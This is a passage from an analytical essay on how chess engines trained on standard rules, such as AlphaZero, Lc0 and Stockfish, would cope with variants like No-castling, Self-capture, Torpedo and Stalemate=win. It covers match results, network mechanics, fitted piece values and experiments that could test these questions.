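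Even after months of studying AlphaZero's no-castling games, Kramnik missed the king move 12...Ke7, which AlphaZero rates as the right plan, and played 12...d6 instead. A king on e7 lets the two rooks protect each other, but in ordinary chess players rarely put it there voluntarily while the queens are still on the board.

In July 2021, Kramnik played a four-game no-castling match against Viswanathan Anand in Dortmund, with DeepMind's support. According to *Anand Beats Kramnik In No Castling Match*, all four games opened with 1.c4. Anand won the first game and the match. A forum thread by Chessqueen and AdminX (2021), *AlphaZero to analyse “no-castling” match*, gives the moves of the first game. Kramnik pushed his h-pawn on moves 9 and 10 and moved his king to f8 on move 11, much as AlphaZero does. Anand left his king on e1 until move 34.

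Kramnik may have learned these moves from AlphaZero, so they are not independent evidence that strong players discover them. The ChessBase notes to the game mistakenly recommend 9...O-O for Black, which is illegal in this match.

In *Kramnik And AlphaZero*, Kramnik predicted that far more than half of no-castling games would have a winner, partly because players could no longer rely on memorised patterns. In Chennai, 24 of the 27 games had a winner. Readers of Shah's report objected that blitz games are often decisive anyway, so the players' old habits may not explain the result. In Dortmund, where players had hours to complete each game, only one of the four games had a winner. To measure the effect of removing castling, the same players would also have to play ordinary chess at the same speed.

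### Engines with castling switched off

The closest thing to a test of standard networks without castling is in jp and Laskos (2019), *AlphaZero No Castling Chess*, a later part of the forum discussion that Ros began. Kai Laskos ran a match between two standard Lc0 networks, one from training run T40 and one from the earlier run T30. The networks played 200 games of ordinary chess and 200 without castling, using search, with a minute per player plus a small increment.

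| | T40 wins | T30 wins | Draws | T40's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 39 | 4 | 157 | 61 ± 21 |
| No castling | 43 | 4 | 153 | 69 ± 22 |

T40 was still stronger than T30 without castling, by about the same amount, so whatever it had learned beyond T30 seems to have remained useful. The share of draws fell by two percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight, which gives no sign that the networks suddenly became worse at protecting their kings.

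The networks may still have carried over habits from ordinary chess. Since both trained on it, they could have wasted the same moves preparing to castle without either gaining an advantage. A match against a network retrained without castling would be more likely to expose such habits.

Laskos also ran 200 games in which only Black was barred from castling. White won 98, drew 95 and lost 7, a score of 73%. White usually scored about 55% with these networks, so losing the right to castle weakened Black by about 135 Elo. That figure includes both the value of castling and any harm from the network playing as if Black could still castle. Repeating the experiment with an agent trained under this one-sided rule would separate the two.

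Stockfish 14, which has no prior to overcome, drew all ten of its no-castling games against Komodo Dragon 2.5 in Chessqueen (2021), *Has anybody done a Non Castling matches between top Engines*. In one game, Dragon, as White, played h4, Kf1, Kg1 and Rh4, then moved the rook across to c4. Stockfish, as Black, moved its f-pawn to f6 and its king to f7. Both are among the retrained agent's routes to king safety.

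So a program can find the new king moves without training on the variant if its search follows the variant's rules, but it may still misjudge how much danger the king is in. Stockfish's network receives no castling rights as input, so it gives a position with the king on e1 the same score whether or not the king can castle. In many of its training positions the king could still castle, so it may score these positions too highly when castling is illegal. Ten draws between two conventional engines can't show whether it does, because both engines could be making the same error.

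Chessqueen and AdminX's thread also includes a July 2021 game in which Stockfish played itself without castling. The first seven moves followed a normal opening with four knights, and the queens were exchanged on move 12. Stockfish may have exchanged queens early because this makes king safety less important, or it may be a coincidence. Birchfield guessed in the same thread that Stockfish was already stronger than AlphaZero at no-castling chess, but the two have not played a match.

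### A test for castling preparations

No published test appears to have counted how often a standard network plays moves that prepare castling in positions without castling rights, whether in Lc0, Stockfish or a search-free transformer. Suitable positions are already available in Chessqueen's thread, where Stefan Pohl offers 29,990 balanced positions from the first six moves of games between players rated at least 2400. He removed the roughly 25% of games in which someone had already castled.

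An experimenter would first have to make sure that castling is disabled. One reader of Shah's Chennai report cleared the castling boxes in ChessBase 15 and found that the program still treated castling as legal for both sides. Shah suggests moving both kings out and back before the game begins. This removes the right to castle, but the king moves would remain in Lc0's record of earlier positions, so setting the castling rights directly is cleaner.

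Let $C(s)$ be the moves in position $s$ that prepare castling, such as moving the last piece between an unmoved king and rook. Let $q'$ be the standard network's prior after deleting castling and rescaling, and $p$ the prior of an agent retrained without castling. Over $N$ positions, the excess probability on castling preparations is

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{m \in C(s)} \max\bigl(0,\; q'(m \mid s) - p(m \mid s)\bigr).$$

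If the standard network gives a knight move a probability of 40% and the retrained agent gives it 35%, the move adds only 0.05 to the sum, even if it looks like preparation for castling. If the retrained agent gives it 5%, the move adds 0.35. This avoids the problem with Nf3, because the move counts as a habit only in positions where the retrained agent rarely plays it.

Two networks trained under the same rules also differ, so $E$ would be above zero even without any habit. The experimenter should therefore also calculate $E$ for a second no-castling network and subtract the result. The No-castling (10) agent would provide a further check, because it should also favor the standard network's excess moves if they are castling preparations.

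Training the no-castling networks is the expensive part. A much smaller test could start with positions in which AlphaZero's choice is already public:

| Position | Usual move in ordinary chess | AlphaZero without castling |
|---|---|---|
| Tarrasch Defence after 7...h6 | 8.O-O | 8.Kf1 |
| Queen's Gambit Accepted after 5...a6 | 6.O-O | 6.h4 |
| The same game after 9...Bb4+ | Block the check | 10.Kf1 |
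| Kalyan–Gukesh after 3...Nf6 | 4.Nf3 | 4.e3 |
| Kalyan–Gukesh after 7.b3 | 7...O-O | 7...h5 |

For each position, the experimenter would turn off castling rights and read a public Lc0 network's move probabilities before any search. The experimenter could use the same positions to test the released transformer. For Stockfish releases before 15.1, which had no Chess960 positions in their training data, the experimenter could compare the evaluations after each move.

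In positions where castling is the usual move, abolishing it shifts its probability to other moves. If most of that probability goes to 8.Kf1 or 6.h4, the network already has a usable substitute for castling. If it goes to ordinary developing moves, the network may be missing the pattern or still playing as if it could castle later. Switching the castling rights in the input on and off would help to show which.

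## Self-capture, new pawn moves and changed piece values

When a variant adds a move, a standard network's policy network was not trained to suggest it, and its value network evaluates every position as if neither player could make it. Among the AlphaZero variants, self-capture changes little beyond adding new moves. More mobile pawns cause a bigger problem because they change the pieces' values, so a standard network also misjudges ordinary captures.

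### The new moves already have output entries

The policy output that Silver and colleagues describe has 73 entries for each of the 64 squares. For each starting square, 56 entries cover a queen's moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight cover a knight's jumps, and nine cover promotions to a knight, bishop or rook. The same entry applies whatever piece is moving and whatever stands on the target square.

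| New move | Output entry | Ordinary move with the same entry |
|---|---|---|
| Rook on h1 takes its own pawn on h4 | h1, three squares forward | Rook from h1 to an empty h4 |
| Pawn jumps from b4 to b6 | b4, two squares forward | Rook or queen from b4 to b6 |
| Pawn steps from c4 to d4 | c4, one square right | Rook, queen or king from c4 to d4 |
| Pawn steps back from d4 to d3 | d4, one square back | Rook, queen or king from d4 to d3 |

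In Torpedo, where pawns may always move two squares, a pawn can promote by jumping from b6 to b8. The network's move entry for two squares forward covers this jump, and the program only has to turn the pawn into a queen. An experimenter would therefore mainly have to change the list of legal moves to run a standard AlphaZero network on these variants. The probability the network then gives to the new moves depends on a detail of its training.

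### Untrained or suppressed

The network first computes a raw score $x_a$ for each entry $a$ and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{x_a}}{\sum_b e^{x_b}}.$$

Training compares these with the probabilities $\pi_a$ that came out of the search. The policy part of the loss changes with each raw score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_a}\left(-\sum_b \pi_b \log p_b\right) = p_a - \pi_a.$$

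The search never plays an illegal move, so $\pi_a = 0$ and the rate is $p_a$. Training therefore keeps lowering an illegal move's score as long as the move has any probability left. If the program removes illegal moves before it computes the probabilities, their scores don't affect the loss, so training doesn't directly change them.

Some programs do learn to give illegal moves low probabilities. Timeroot (2018) complained in *Policy network penalized incorrectly on invalid moves* that an open-source AlphaZero implementation was trained this way, so its output reflected how often a move is legal as well as how good it is. In *Learning to favor legal moves* (2018), a discussion about Leela Chess Zero, one participant pointed out that ignoring illegal moves takes more computation than training their probabilities down to zero. Silver and colleagues set the probabilities of illegal moves to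 zero and rescale the rest, but they don't specify whether this happens before the loss is calculated. The cloned transformers choose among all 1,968 outputs without such a filter, so their training also lowers the probabilities of illegal moves.

Suppression is the worse case for self-capture. A network trained this way learns to lower the entry for h1 to h4 exactly when its own pawn stands on h4, which is when the new rule makes the move legal. Without suppression, the network extrapolates the prior from positions where h4 was empty or held an enemy piece. That prior could be high or low, and it would be weak evidence of whether the self-capture is good.

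### A rook takes its own pawn

The position below comes from a Self-capture game that AlphaZero played against itself at about a minute per move. White is about to make its 16th move.

```
8   r . b . . b k .
7   p p . . . p . .
6   . . n . r n . .
5   q . . p p . B .
4   . . P . . . . P
3   P . . . P . . .
2   . P Q N . P P .
1   . . K R . B . R

    a b c d e f g h
```

White has given up a knight for two pawns and needs an attack. The queen on c2 is aiming at h7, but the pawn on h4 blocks the rook on h1. AlphaZero played 16.Rxh4, taking its own pawn and opening the file. If White later plays Bxf6 and Black recaptures with the rook, Qh7+ follows, with the rook on h4 protecting the queen. This would be checkmate under ordinary rules, but in Self-capture chess Black's king can escape by taking its own bishop on f8.

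Black replied 16...Bg7, which clears f8 for the king, and the game ended in a draw. According to Tomašev and colleagues, White could have opened the file a move earlier with 15.Rxh2. AlphaZero pushed the pawn first, so that its rook would land on the fourth rank and control more squares.

A standard network with search would find the king's escape with little trouble. After Qh7+, taking the bishop is Black's only legal move, so rescaling gives it a probability of 100%, however small its raw probability was. The value network can also evaluate the position after 16.Rxh4 to some extent, because it looks like one where Black has captured the h-pawn. Getting the search to try 16.Rxh4 is harder.

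In the search formula used for Lc0, a move with a very small prior $P$ gets its first visit after roughly

$$N \approx \left(\frac{Q}{cP}\right)^2$$

passes, where $Q$ is the value of the move the program already likes. With $Q = 0.05$ and $c = 2$, the full formula gives about 74,000 passes for a prior of 1 in 10,000, which would take AlphaZero about a second at its 2017 match speed. For a prior of 1 in 100,000, it gives 6.4 million passes, or about 80 seconds. A program with a minute per move would never try the move.

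The program would find the new move much sooner if its other moves were all losing. In this formula, an unvisited move starts with a value of 0, which is higher than a losing move's negative average. Search is therefore better at finding a self-capture that saves a lost position than at finding one that improves a good position.

The same prior also guides the search through the opponent's replies. If the search misses a strong self-capture by the opponent, the program overrates the line and becomes more likely to choose it.

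Giving every new move a minimum prior of 1% would reduce the number of passes before the first visit to about 80. However, White's 20 legal self-captures in the position above would together take up 20% of the prior, and most of them are absurd, such as the king taking its own queen. Briefly training the network under the new rules would probably work better.

### How often retrained agents use the new moves

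Tomašev and colleagues counted the new moves in the games played at one second per move, and *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* gives the corresponding figures for the games played at one minute per move.

| Variant | Games with a new move, 1 second | Games with a new move, 1 minute | Share of all moves, 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-capture | 52.5% | 42% | 0.7% |
| Semi-torpedo | 88% | 83% | 1.2% |
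| Torpedo | 94% | 94% | 2.4% |
| Pawn-back | 96.3% | 97% | Not given |
| Pawn-sideways | 99.6% | 100% | 11.4% |

At these rates, a game of 68 moves per side, the median for ordinary chess at one minute per move, would have about one self-capture, three torpedo moves or 15 sideways pawn moves.

At one second per move, 86.9% of AlphaZero's self-captures gave up a pawn, 5.3% a bishop, 4.5% a knight, 2.3% a rook and 1% a queen. With a minute per move, self-captures were less common and 95% of them gave up a pawn, so some of the self-captures of other pieces at one second may have been mistakes. When AlphaZero captured its own queen, the move was mostly unnecessary and came in a position it was already winning, since it had no incentive to win quickly.

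The counts understate the effect of the new rules because players also have to prevent the new moves. Kramnik noticed that some Torpedo games contain few two-square pawn moves because both sides arrange their pawns to block these moves or to capture en passant. A standard network could match almost every move the retrained agent plays in such a game and still lose because it lets one opposing pawn advance freely.

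In Pawn-sideways chess, the new moves also make some familiar strategic judgments wrong. Kramnik says permanent pawn weaknesses no longer exist, because a badly placed pawn can move to another file. A value network trained on standard chess has learned to penalise such weaknesses and would still do so here.

### Fitting piece values

For each variant, Tomašev and colleagues estimated what the pieces are worth from the fast games. They describe a position by a list $d$, which contains a constant 1 and the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The predicted result is

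$$g_w(s) = \tanh(w^{\top} d),$$

where tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. They chose the weights $w$ that minimise the average of $(z - g_w(s))^2$, where $z$ is the actual result, and then divided every weight by the pawn's.

| Variant | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Self-capture | 1 | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 |
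| Torpedo | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Because a pawn always counts as 1, a lower value for the knight can mean a weaker knight or a stronger pawn. A stronger pawn would lower all the other values by the same proportion, which is close to what happened. In Torpedo, the knight, bishop and queen are worth 25 to 26% less than in classical chess, and in Pawn-sideways they are worth 38 to 41% less. The rook seems to lose more (36% and 47%), but its classical value of 5.63 is unusually high. Against the traditional value of 5, its drops would be 28% and 40%, in line with the other pieces.

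Faster promotion would explain why pawns are stronger in Torpedo. A pawn on the fourth rank needs four moves to promote in ordinary chess but two in Torpedo. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, found that in ordinary games between people, a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) on the seventh rank is worth almost as much as a knight. That pawn is one move from promotion. In Torpedo, a passed pawn on the sixth rank is also one move away, instead of two.

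One of the Torpedo games shows this. White's bishop attacked both a knight and a pawn, and AlphaZero, playing Black, advanced the pawn and gave up the knight. White soon had both bishops and an extra piece for two pawns, but Black's remaining pawns were dangerous enough to force a draw.

### Two exchanges

Adding up the values shows who gains from an exchange. The table gives the net gain in pawns for the player who makes it.

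| Exchange | Classical | Self-capture | Torpedo | Pawn-sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win a knight, give up three pawns | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.75 | −1.20 |
| Win two pawns, give up a bishop | −1.33 | −1.22 | −0.46 | +0.02 |

Winning a knight for three pawns is an even trade in classical chess, where the knight is worth 3.05. In Torpedo, the knight is worth only 2.25, so the same trade loses three quarters of a pawn. Giving up a bishop for two pawns is clearly bad in classical chess but is an even trade in Pawn-sideways, where the bishop is worth 1.98. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* notes that the Pawn-sideways agent often prefers two pawns to a knight or bishop, which fits these figures.

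A standard value network has no explicit list of piece values, but it learned from classical results, so it should evaluate both exchanges roughly according to the values in the classical column. It would accept the knight in Torpedo and refuse the two pawns in Pawn-sideways. Raising the prior of the new moves would not correct these mistakes, because all the moves involved are legal in ordinary chess.

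Search should correct some of these misjudgements in Torpedo. If the three pawns can advance freely, a promotion may be only a few moves away, and the search can reach it. In Pawn-sideways, mobile pawns help more gradually, by improving the pawn structure, so a search that stops after 20 plies may still score the position by the old values.

### How reliable are the values?

Pav used a similar method on about 3 million human games played on Lichess in 2013 and 2014, taking one position from each. The model predicts the winner from the difference in pieces and the players' ratings. An extra pawn was worth as much as a rating lead of 68 points, a knight 195, a bishop 214, a rook 311 and a queen 650. Measured in pawns, the knight is worth 2.9, the bishop 3.2, the rook 4.6 and the queen 9.6. Apart from the rook, these values are within 0.2 pawns of AlphaZero's in classical chess.

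The fitted values depend heavily on which positions are included. Pav's main figures exclude positions in which the next move is a capture. When he included them, the knight's value fell from 2.9 pawns to 2.4, because a player who has just won a piece is often about to lose one in return. That drop is more than half the difference between classical chess and Torpedo. Tomašev and colleagues describe no such filter. Torpedo is more tactical than classical chess, so its games may contain more unfinished exchanges, which would make its pieces look weaker than they are. This could explain part of the drop in Torpedo, but probably not the 40% loss in Pawn-sideways.

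Extra pieces may also correlate with wins without causing them. Among people, the better player tends to win both pieces and the game, which is why Pav adjusts for ratings. AlphaZero's games avoid this problem because the same network plays both sides. But AlphaZero usually gives up a piece only when it gets something in return. The positions in which it is a knight down are therefore better than a typical position with a knight missing, so the fit undervalues the knight.

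Pav suggests a cleaner experiment, in which a program adds or removes a piece in randomly chosen positions and plays each position out with and without the change. For the AlphaZero variants, this would measure what a knight is worth when no player has chosen to sacrifice it.

Piece values also vary widely between positions, which an average doesn't show. *PAWN* (2026) trains a network to predict what a piece is worth in a particular position, and in one example it values a piece on d6 at about seven pawns. A standard network could therefore be right about a knight-for-pawns exchange in some Torpedo positions, even though it is wrong on average.

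Other variants change piece values too. Pav found smaller values in atomic chess, and negative ones in antichess, where players try to lose their pieces. Droste and Fürnkranz had earlier used self-play to learn piece values for atomic chess, for a form of antichess, and for Crazyhouse, in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. They also found values quite different from those of standard chess.

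### Openings that one new move changes

A single extra option can change the evaluation of an opening. In the Sveshnikov Sicilian, Black pushes a pawn to e5 and accepts a lasting weakness on d5. In the usual move order, White's knight goes to b5 on move 6, Black replies 6...d6, and White normally keeps an advantage with 7.Bg5. In Semi-torpedo chess, Black can answer with 7...a6 8.Na3 d4, moving the pawn past the weak square in one turn. If White takes the pawn en passant, Black's bishop takes the knight on a3, and AlphaZero rates the position as equal.

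Self-capture has a similar effect in one line of the Ruy Lopez. White plays g3 to attack a black queen on h4, and in ordinary chess White is then much better. In Self-capture chess, the queen can retreat to h7 by taking its own pawn there, which makes the position equal. White has a better move earlier in the line, so this hardly affects the opening as a whole. The retrained agent's main reply to 1.e4 is still the Berlin Defence.

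The results from the four fixed openings vary in the same way. No-castling chess is more decisive than classical chess overall, but the Dutch Defence is no better for White in it than in classical chess. The Chigorin Defence is harder for Black to hold in No-castling and Torpedo, but not in Stalemate=win. Alekhine's Defence produced many more decisive games in Torpedo, No-castling and Pawn-sideways. Pawn-sideways was also the worst variant for the King's Gambit, though games with more thinking time still mostly ended in draws.

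An experimenter therefore can't correct a standard network's opening evaluations by adding a fixed bonus for White in each variant, because the size of the error depends on how the new rule affects each opening.

### When stalemate wins

Openings in Stalemate=win are almost the same as in classical chess. After 1.e4, the retrained agent plays the Berlin Defence, as classical AlphaZero does. Two of Black's moves come in a different order, but both lines reach the same position after eight moves and are then identical through White's 11th move.

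Counting stalemate as a win changes the results of some endgames. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. White can keep the pawn only by playing Ke6, which stalemates Black. This is a draw under ordinary rules but a win under the changed rule. Two knights can also beat a bare king by forcing stalemate.

These endings seldom decide a game between strong players. Compared with classical chess, Stalemate=win had only 2.4% fewer draws at one second per move and 0.8% fewer at one minute. Kramnik attributes this to the weaker side usually having enough ways to avoid the lost endings. At one second per move, 37.2% of the decisive games ended in stalemate, but this figure exaggerates the rule's importance because AlphaZero often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate.

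A standard network would probably lose little strength overall, but it would be consistently wrong about these endings. Its value network learned that many positions with a king and pawn against a king are draws. With the pawn on e7, a search using the new rule finds the win immediately. If the pawn is still far from promotion, the search may not reach the stalemate and will rely on the value network's old evaluation. The mistake does the most harm when the network is a pawn down, because it may exchange its last pieces to reach an ending that is drawn in standard chess but lost under the new rule.

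For endings with three or four pieces, a program could calculate the correct result of every position under both sets of rules by working backwards from the final positions. An experimenter could then pick the positions whose result changes and measure how many search passes a standard network needs to play them correctly. This test needs no retrained agent, because those results provide the right answers.
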